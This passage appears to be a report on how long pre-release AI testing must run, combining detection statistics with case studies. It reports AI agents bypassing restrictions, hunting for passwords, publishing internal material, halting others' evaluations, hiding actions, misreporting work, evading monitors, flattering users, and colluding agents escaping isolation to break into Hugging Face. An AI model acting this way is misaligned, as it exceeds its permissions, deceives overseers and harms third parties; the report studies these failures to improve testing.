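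Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking humans 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the problem mainly affects measurements of older and weaker models.

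Some long tasks are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer than models from a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to be cautious about letting them replace experts in grading open-ended work.

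When a task has no automatic check, experts must grade a new model's answers after it produces them. Each extra run gives them more to read, so a larger computing budget can make it harder to finish testing in the time available.

### How many rounds fit into a testing window

Suppose that one run of a long task takes 24 hours and that people need another 8 to read the transcript, find the fault and repair it. One full cycle then takes 32 hours, so a team can complete three cycles in five days (120 hours) and 21 in 28 days (672 hours). These numbers stay the same whether the team has one machine or 1,000.

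The difference matters when each fault becomes visible only after the team has repaired the one before. Suppose an agent has four such faults. The team needs four cycles and a fifth run before it sees the agent succeed, which takes 152 hours, or just over six days. A five-day test would end before then, while a 28-day test would have three weeks to spare. With only two faults, the longer test would have no advantage on this task because both tests would find the capability.

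The example assumes that somebody is ready to read a run's output as soon as it ends. A team that gets the model at 9 a.m. on a Monday and works only from nine to five on weekdays would complete two cycles by Friday evening and 11 in four weeks. Night and weekend shifts would nearly double the four-week total.

Faster reading helps only up to a point. If eight people shared the reading and finished in one hour, the team could complete four cycles in five days and 26 in 28 days. Even with instant reading, the 24-hour run would limit the team to one cycle a day. A faster model would help more. If the run took six hours and the reading still took eight, the team could complete eight cycles in five days and 48 in 28 days.

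With more machines, a team can, for example, run 50 versions of the scaffold at once, attempt every task ten times and test several budgets side by side within each cycle. If it can guess the likely faults in advance, it can include versions with different combinations of repairs and may get past several faults in one cycle. This works for familiar faults, but the team cannot prepare repairs for faults it has not anticipated.

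A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice, the whole process, including set-up and practice rounds, typically takes at least one to two weeks. Runs often need restarting because the infrastructure fails or a task turns out to be faulty. Afterwards, several people check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR looks at whether the model had enough tokens. Doubling the number of machines would shorten only the part that already takes about a day. METR is trying to speed up the rest, so the process may not always take this long.

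Testers can also shorten the cycle by reading a transcript while the agent is still working, stopping a run that has clearly failed, or restarting from a saved point just before the fault. These methods save the most time when the fault appears early. If an agent works well for 20 hours and then makes a subtle mistake, testers still have to wait those 20 hours at least once.

Longer time horizons could make this worse. METR's trend would reach tasks of about 272 hours in a year. If an agent worked four times as fast as a person, it would take 68 hours to run one. With 8 hours of reading after each run, five days would allow only one full cycle and 28 days would allow eight. Faster chips and more efficient models might offset much of the added time. But a testing window that allows several chances to repair an agent today could allow only one for the longest tasks that a later model can do.

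## How the chance of detection grows with testing

The more often a team repeats a test, the more likely it is to see a rare behaviour, and simple formulas describe how quickly that chance grows. These formulas apply to capabilities, propensities and safeguard failures alike. They also show that a discovery after two months implies very little about a one-week test.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

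The formula for repeated attempts at a task works for any behaviour. If the behaviour has a chance p of appearing in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a capability appears in any one trial with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so a tester needs about 3/p trials. Conversely, after n trials without a single occurrence, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

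We can apply this to rates that Anthropic has published. In April 2026, it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that during monitored internal use, the model tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of single responses and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. In some of the dishonest responses, it planted a flaw in software it was checking and then presented the flaw as one it had found.

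| Rate per sample | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 21% |
| 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 0.5% |

The last column uses 2,300 because Anthropic's automated audit of each model consists of 2,300 sessions, in which another AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated scenarios. A session can contain dozens of conversations, so a behaviour has more chances to appear in one than in a single completion. If each session had 100 completions, and each behaviour was as common in them as in real use, the audit would almost certainly catch the 0.01% behaviour and would have a 37% chance of catching the rarer one.

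The published rates are upper limits, so the true rates may be lower and testing may need more samples. The rates are also based mostly on earlier versions of the model and on work by Anthropic's own staff, which may differ from other people's work.

Targeted tests can make a rare behaviour much more common. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most frequent when the model lacked access it needed or when a fault blocked its work. If a scenario built around such an obstacle raised the rate from 0.01% to 1%, a tester would need 300 samples instead of 30,000. However, the tester has to think of the obstacle first, and the result doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

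Testers also have to notice the behaviour when it appears. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to ChatGPT users for new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they assumed that their automated audit would recognise a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The lowest rate they could reliably detect was then about 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average, compared with three under the simpler rule.

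Computers can generate short replies in parallel, so a developer with enough chips could collect 1.5 million of them even in a short testing window. Cost is more of a problem for long agent sessions. The long hacking runs described in the previous section cost an average of $10 each. At that price, 30,000 sessions would cost $300,000 and 1.5 million would cost $15 million.

### What a discovery on day 60 implies

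A similar formula works for days. The simplest model gives testers the same chance of finding a capability each day, however long they have already searched. If the average time to discovery is m days, the chance of finding it within a window of w days is:

1 − e^(−w/m)

If finding the capability takes an average of 60 days of testing, a one-week test finds it 11% of the time, a four-week test 37% and a six-month test 95%.

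The anonymous tester's account of GPT-4, in which some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months, isn't enough to justify applying the 11% to that model. The 11% assumes an average of 60 days, and one discovery on day 60 doesn't establish that average. The true average could be much shorter if the testers were unlucky, or much longer if they were lucky.

The 95% interval for the average discovery time includes every average for which day 60 would fall outside the earliest 2.5% and the latest 2.5% of outcomes. Discovery takes more than 3.69 times the average in 2.5% of cases and less than 0.0253 times the average in another 2.5%. The interval therefore runs from 60 / 3.69, or about 16 days, to 60 / 0.0253, or about 2,370 days (six and a half years).

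| Testing window | Chance if the average is 16 days | If it is 60 days | If it is 2,370 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 35% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 4 weeks | 82% | 37% | 1.2% |
| 6 months | Almost 100% | 95% | 7% |

So the single observation is compatible with a chance of detection within one week anywhere from about 0.3% to 35%. Ten independent discoveries that took 60 days on average would narrow the interval for the average to between 35 and 125 days, and the one-week chance to between 5% and 18%. No developer has published such a set of discovery times.

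Even this wide interval assumes that the discovery was typical, but people are more likely to talk about late discoveries. Suppose testers are looking for 40 capabilities, and each takes two weeks to find on average. There is a 43% chance that at least one will take more than 60 days. A journalist who hears only about that one would estimate an 11% chance of finding a capability within a week, when the true chance for each is 39%.

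There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because testers can report only what they found before they stopped. An account of a six-month programme leaves out anything that would have taken longer to find. The GPT-4 story does not show which bias is larger.

### Several insights in sequence

The constant-chance model suits a capability that one lucky prompt can reveal. Other capabilities emerge only after testers have several insights in a particular order. For example, testers may be able to see one fault only after repairing an earlier one. Such a capability can take a long time to find even if each step is quick.

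Suppose a team needs four insights, each building on the last and taking five days on average. Each insight has a 75% chance of taking less than a week. But the chance of reaching all four within a week is only 5%, because nearly every one would have to come quickly. Within four weeks, the chance is 81%.

If a capability instead needs only one insight, which also takes 20 days to find on average, the team has a 30% chance of finding it in one week and a 75% chance in four weeks. Shortening the test from four weeks to one therefore reduces the chance of discovery by 45 percentage points for the single insight and by 76 for the sequence, although the average time to discovery is the same.

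### When more testers can replace more days

If finding a capability takes only one insight, extra testers can make up for a shorter testing period. If one team would take 60 days on average to find the capability, 26 equally good teams working separately would have a 95% chance that at least one of them found it within a week. The teams would need different ideas, since 26 teams trying the same prompts are little better than one.

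For the sequence of four insights, the benefit of adding teams depends on whether they share what they learn. If ten teams work separately and each has a 5% chance of finishing within a week, there is a 42% chance that at least one finishes. If they shared every insight immediately and this made each step ten times as fast, they would almost certainly finish. But extra testers cannot shorten the test runs, so four steps that each need a two-day run would still take at least eight days.

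Some evidence comes from fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computer time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They concluded that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but that finding each additional flaw within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, by two in one of their examples.

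The first conclusion, that doubling the machines halves the time needed, is an assumption rather than a finding. Instead of running their tests on more machines, Böhme and Falk divided the recorded times by two, four and so on, assuming that machines could share their discoveries without losing any time. The second conclusion comes from the data, and it applies to time as well as machines. Easy flaws turn up early, and those that remain are harder and harder to find.

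If dangerous capabilities followed the same pattern, with one more discovery for each doubling of effort, extending a test from one week to four would add two discoveries, and finding two more would take another 12 weeks. If users sent a released model a million times as many prompts as its testers had, they would add about 20 doublings, which no realistic testing period could match. However, nobody has shown that the pattern holds for AI models. Human testers reason about where to look, and a good idea can save them many doublings of effort.

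### Estimating what is still unfound

Testers can use the discoveries they have made to estimate how much they are still missing. The standard method, Good-Turing estimation, relies on things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, the next bird may well belong to a new one. If every species has turned up dozens of times, a new one is unlikely. The estimated chance that the next observation will be something new is:

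number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, treating each route through a program's code as a species. In his main example, he tested a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, 447 of them exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore about 447 / 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, only 95 routes had been found exactly once, and the estimate had dropped to 8 in 10 million.

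No input had crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new route, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new route was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that it would cause a crash. Without this estimate, a tester would have had little basis for judging the risk, because the time since the last new route was a poor guide. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes. After 24 hours, it had found a new route 31 seconds earlier, although new routes had become about ten times as rare.

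Another formula, from ecology, estimates how many species remain undiscovered. It squares the number of species seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. At 12 hours, 447 routes had been visited once and 70 twice, which gives 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,430 undiscovered routes, so Böhme's extended display showed 78% of all routes as found. But after a week, he estimated the total at 5,408, which means the fuzzer had probably found about 91% of them by hour 12. The early estimate of undiscovered routes was therefore probably too high, though some did remain.

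The extrapolations can also be too low. Ten minutes into the test, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. It covered 83.3%, because it uses its discoveries to guide later tests and had just reached a new part of the program. A tester who works out how to give a model a new tool could cause a similar jump, which a count of earlier discoveries would not have predicted.

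A red team testing an AI model could sort its results by kind of harmful behaviour. If 40 kinds had each appeared exactly once in 2,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt would reveal a new kind would be about 2%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that an estimate from 2,000 samples is within about 11 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The guarantee has to cover every possible case, so the usual error is much smaller, but a small red-teaming exercise can support only a weak guarantee. The guarantee also requires independent attempts, while red-teamers usually follow up on whatever has just worked.

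The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide behaviours into kinds, and it doesn't account for severity. If there is a 2% chance of seeing something new, the new behaviour could be a trivial variation or the model's most dangerous ability. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely for anyone to rely on it. Safety testers could use something similar, because seeing a dangerous behaviour once gives them little basis for predicting when it will recur.

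### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

Good-Turing estimation gives the chance of seeing something new but not what it will be. Testers who already know which behaviour worries them can learn more from failed attempts to elicit it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a prompt that fails once may work if somebody sends it thousands of times. The paper defines a prompt's "elicitation probability" as the share of its responses that show the unwanted behaviour.

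Testers estimate the elicitation probability, p, for each prompt in a sample and keep the ten prompts with the highest values. They then fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and use it to predict how high p would go in a larger sample.

In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, the best prompt in a typical hundred might work once in 10,000 tries, and the best in a thousand might work once in 1,000 tries. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The next two values would be 2.25 and about 1.69, so the best prompt in 10,000 should work about 0.6% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 2%.

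The overall risk also includes the weaker prompts. If prompt i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one bad response when people send each prompt once is:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n)

This is the section's first formula, but with a different rate for each trial. Jones and colleagues found that the resulting probability can be high even if no single prompt works often.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 computer-written prompts. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 prompts to forecast this probability for the most effective of 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, 72% were.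 The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more, although mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than the top ten. Forecasting too high is the safer mistake here. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

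A developer can probably tolerate a tenfold error in a forecast of one failure in a billion uses, but not in a forecast of one failure a month. The experiments covered increases in scale of up to about a thousandfold, but real use may be a million times larger than a test. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, but attackers learn and change their approach.

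Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed to measure a rare response to one prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To need fewer tries, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the normal model's rate of harmful answers, and 500 samples were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals.

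In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior using only the model's responses. They divide the behavior into levels of severity and multiply the probabilities of moving from each level to the next. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, and 10% of prompts at each level reach the next, the probability of reaching the fourth level is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. They don't have to sample 10,000 prompts to estimate this, and they obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured excessively long and repetitive answers, which are easy to grade by degree. A test that records only success or failure has no intermediate levels for the method to use. Their results also varied a lot with the way they generated prompts.

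The chemical and biological experiments by Jones and colleagues and the harmful requests used by Angell and colleagues mainly test safeguards, because the model could often produce the harmful answer but had learned to refuse. The same mathematics could forecast rare successes at a difficult task, but only if some attempts have a measurable chance of success.

### When more repeats don't help

All these formulas assume that the test can show the behaviour. If an agent lacks a tool that an attack requires, p is zero, so the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − 0)^n, is zero for every n. Repeated failures then give testers no more information than the first. If testers think there is a 60% chance that their set-up can show a capability, their chance of finding it cannot exceed 60%, however many tests they run.

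Repeated tests can be less informative when they resemble one another. Anthropic drew its 2,300 audit sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, two for each. If a scenario either always or never triggers a behaviour, the second session adds nothing, and the chance of detecting a behaviour that 0.01% of scenarios trigger would be 11% rather than 21%. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so thousands of repeats of one wording are a poor guide to how often another wording will produce harmful answers.

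Anthropic acknowledged that its audits struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour occurred. Such behaviour could occur far less often in an audit than in real use, in which case a chance of detection calculated from the real-use rate would be too high.

OpenAI has measured how much an unrealistic set-up can matter. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They report that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing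 to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and later found a rate of 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More samples from the same simulation would have made the predictions more precise but would not have corrected the errors these differences caused.

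Testers can raise the chance of detection by varying the set-up. Suppose each set-up has a 20% chance of being able to show a capability, and those that can show it do so in 1% of runs. With 10,000 runs in one set-up, the chance of finding the capability is 20%. With 1,000 runs in each of ten set-ups that succeed or fail independently, it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Both approaches use the same amount of computing, but the second requires people to design nine more set-ups, and a short testing window may not leave time for that.

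## Capabilities and behaviours found after testing ended

In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to decide whether its staff could safely start using Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The review found no reason to stop, and the model's most worrying behaviour appeared over the following weeks. Anthropic later published what it had checked and why it thought the checks had fallen short, so this is the best-documented case of a short test missing something important.

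### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview had improved so much in training that the company added a step, because a very capable model acting against Anthropic's interests could do serious damage inside its systems. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel, including:

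- a larger version of Anthropic's usual automated audit, with a variant that suppressed the model's evaluation awareness
- tests of how well the model could evade safeguards, and of whether it was underperforming on purpose in dangerous-capability tests
- a measurement of how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents
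- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal the company's most important cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. But the team found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitted a wrong proof. The team found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing unwanted goals, and recommended going ahead. Staff got access on 24 February.

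Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents. When something blocked its work, the model sometimes took drastic measures to finish. It searched for passwords nobody had given it, bypassed restrictions, and in one case published internal material on a public website. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations too. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic changed its training in response. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the tasks people had set it, but by means they did not want.

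The incidents mainly concern propensity. Getting round a restriction takes skill, but Anthropic was surprised by how the model used that skill when nobody had asked it to. Yet in tests designed to separate the model's choices from its abilities, every version seemed to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the new model's greater danger to its abilities and to the harder, less closely supervised work people gave it.

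### Why the review missed the behaviour

Anthropic gives three reasons why its testing missed some behaviour. First, its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that testers would need many such sessions to see it. Second, only a few people had access to the model, which limited the variety of work it was given. Third, a one-day deadline encouraged the team to focus on the most obvious failures.

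Only the last reason is purely about time. A rough calculation shows how much the number of users could matter. Staff had used the model for 42 days when Anthropic published its findings on 7 April. If there were 36 significant incidents, spread evenly over that period, the rate would be about 0.86 a day. The chance of at least one in any 24 hours of normal company-wide use would be 1 − e^(−0.86), or 58%. If the small testing group used the model only 1% as much as the whole company, its chance of seeing an incident would be under 1% in a day and about 11% in two weeks.

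The 36 and the 1% are guesses, and the early versions probably misbehaved more often than the average suggests. Still, on these figures, giving more people access would have helped far more than having the same small group test for another two weeks. Extra days would also have allowed more automated sessions, which matters because finding rare behaviours takes large samples, but those sessions would still have been poor imitations of long, real tasks. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait (see the section on minimum testing periods).

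Anthropic also concluded that its team should have fixed faults in the checks beforehand by rehearsing them on an earlier checkpoint. A rehearsal would have freed some of the 24 hours without delaying anyone.

Anthropic's automated review of several hundred thousand training episodes found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of all episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At those rates, 300,000 episodes would contain roughly 150 attempts and 30 successes. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour in training before it gave staff the model, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. A longer review of the same training data would have found more examples without answering that question.

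Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, confirms that the most concerning early behaviour appeared when staff used the model for complex internal work, and that the company's evaluation suite had not shown it. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili argue from this case that testing before deployment is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They would rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use.

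This argument is convincing for behaviour that arises in ordinary work, but weaker for many dangerous capabilities, since staff who use a model to write software are unlikely to discover that it can help make a biological weapon. Real use can also miss behaviour. In a small pilot, outside partners reported no serious incidents, although some had used the earlier, more reckless versions. Monitoring reveals a harmful action only once the model has attempted it, so the company has to be able to contain the damage.

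Anthropic also discovered mistakes in its own procedures during the model's development. In about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training, a technical error let the software that scored the model see its written reasoning. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people monitoring the model. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect the error had. The same thing had happened when Anthropic trained two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. A longer test of the finished model could easily have missed it, because the fault was in the training software. Anthropic also says in the system card that other oversights, found late in the evaluation, had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

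### The weakness in HAWK

A clearer example of a capability discovered late came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

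HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but they had not shown whether this was possible for HAWK. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

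The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work, so a single agent tested alone might have failed.

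Anthropic gave selected partners the model in April and told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so it found the attack within three months of the launch. At launch, it reported that the model could find programming errors in cryptographic software. Finding a flaw in the underlying mathematics is a different task, and none of the cybersecurity tests listed in the system card targeted it. As part of the later research, Anthropic and several universities built CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark for such attacks.

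Running the launch tests for more weeks would probably not have revealed the ability, because those tests did not include the problem. Although 60 hours would fit into a one-week testing window, a team would have had to choose HAWK from a long list of possible targets before release, without knowing which of them had a weakness the model could find. If each attempt cost $100,000, trying 100 targets would cost $10 million.

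A companion result shows how testers can test for an ability and still miss it. Another Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption method. In the first runs, the model reported that there was nothing to find. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. Mythos Preview then rewrote its own scaffold to make its agents search for new ideas.

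The researcher next chose a harder target, a version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and sent three more short messages over the following days, mostly telling the model not to settle for easy results. After about a week, the model had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though the attack does not threaten the full version of AES.

A tester who accepted the first answer would have recorded a failure, and rerunning the original instructions for a month might have kept producing the same one. The crucial prompt took minutes to write, but the model then needed days to find the attack, and checking the result could take much longer. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because the researchers could run it from start to finish. The AES attack would take far too much computation to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it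 was correct. At the end of a short testing window, they would have had only the model's unconfirmed claim.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4

Some faults become obvious soon after release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model overly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users, including some that the model supported delusions.

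GPT-4o's sycophancy was another failure of propensity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises one of OpenAI's conclusions, that companies should test a model's behaviour as they would any safety risk. This implies that OpenAI had tested for flattery less strictly than for other dangers.

Public use is a far larger test than any company can run in private. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. Even if each of them used it only once a week, that would be about 3 million people an hour. No private test could match this for finding a very rare behaviour. But people noticed the model's flattery so quickly that it cannot have been rare, and a test designed to measure it might have needed only hours. Another month of tests for something else would not necessarily have helped.

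Later tools also changed what people could get from the older GPT-4 models. In the cases described earlier, a new scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting memory flaws, and ChemCrow gave a language model specialist chemistry tools. Testers could not have used these systems before they existed, but they could have built something similar, as Andrew White did while testing GPT-4 for OpenAI. Whether a capability counts as made possible by later tools or as under-elicited therefore depends on how much testers are expected to build.

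### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a capability test at OpenAI led to a real attack on another company. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products to see what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many agents working on these 198 tasks kept going and looked for ways to cheat.

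The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways round both restrictions, exchanged what they had learned, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

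The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test but gave the others useful information. The usual formula for repeated attempts treats each attempt as independent, so it doesn't account for one agent's discovery helping hundreds of others. Scores from agents kept isolated could therefore understate what the same agents can do together.

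The size of the difference is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied on records of the incident and did not run a controlled comparison between groups and single agents. OpenAI was also allowed to remove non-public information from their account, although the researchers say they note any omission that is important to their conclusions.

The incident also revealed tendencies in the agents' behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cheated often in METR's tests, so its tendency to cheat was no surprise, but the cooperation was less expected. Of 533 agents using the shared message board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined in, often after writing that doing so was outside their task or unethical. A few refused. OpenAI discovered only during its investigation that, in rare cases in training, agents without any tool for cooperating had found a way to do so.

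These results are weak evidence of how often the public products would behave the same way. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that giving the model ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100.

The third failure was in containment. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws. The company also had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated the monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. OpenAI estimates that the system it built afterwards would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

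OpenAI had about six weeks to recognise the danger before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a lack of testing time does not explain the breach. An internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. The evaluations restarted on 8 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face three days later. Anthropic and Meta later said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

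Once OpenAI knew to look for this behaviour, it built a test by adding surrounding systems to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so that a model could attack those systems instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests. At that rate, five runs would have a 98% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. OpenAI published this result within eight weeks of the break-in. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities gave no comparable figure for this propensity.

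### Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI caught a dangerous capability in Astra before release. Astra is a later model that was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on internal tests from the preceding few days and on expert judgement.

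A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have come across those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating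 system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Testing gave cause for concern within a few days, but a firm conclusion took weeks. Before reaching it, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. The finding came in time for the decision about public release, but the pause shows that some internal work had already been going on under weaker protection.

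### Sorting the discoveries

The table sorts these cases by how each discovery came about. The last column compares the original test with a longer one that used the same methods.

| Discovery | What it concerns | How it came about | Would a longer test of the same kind have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
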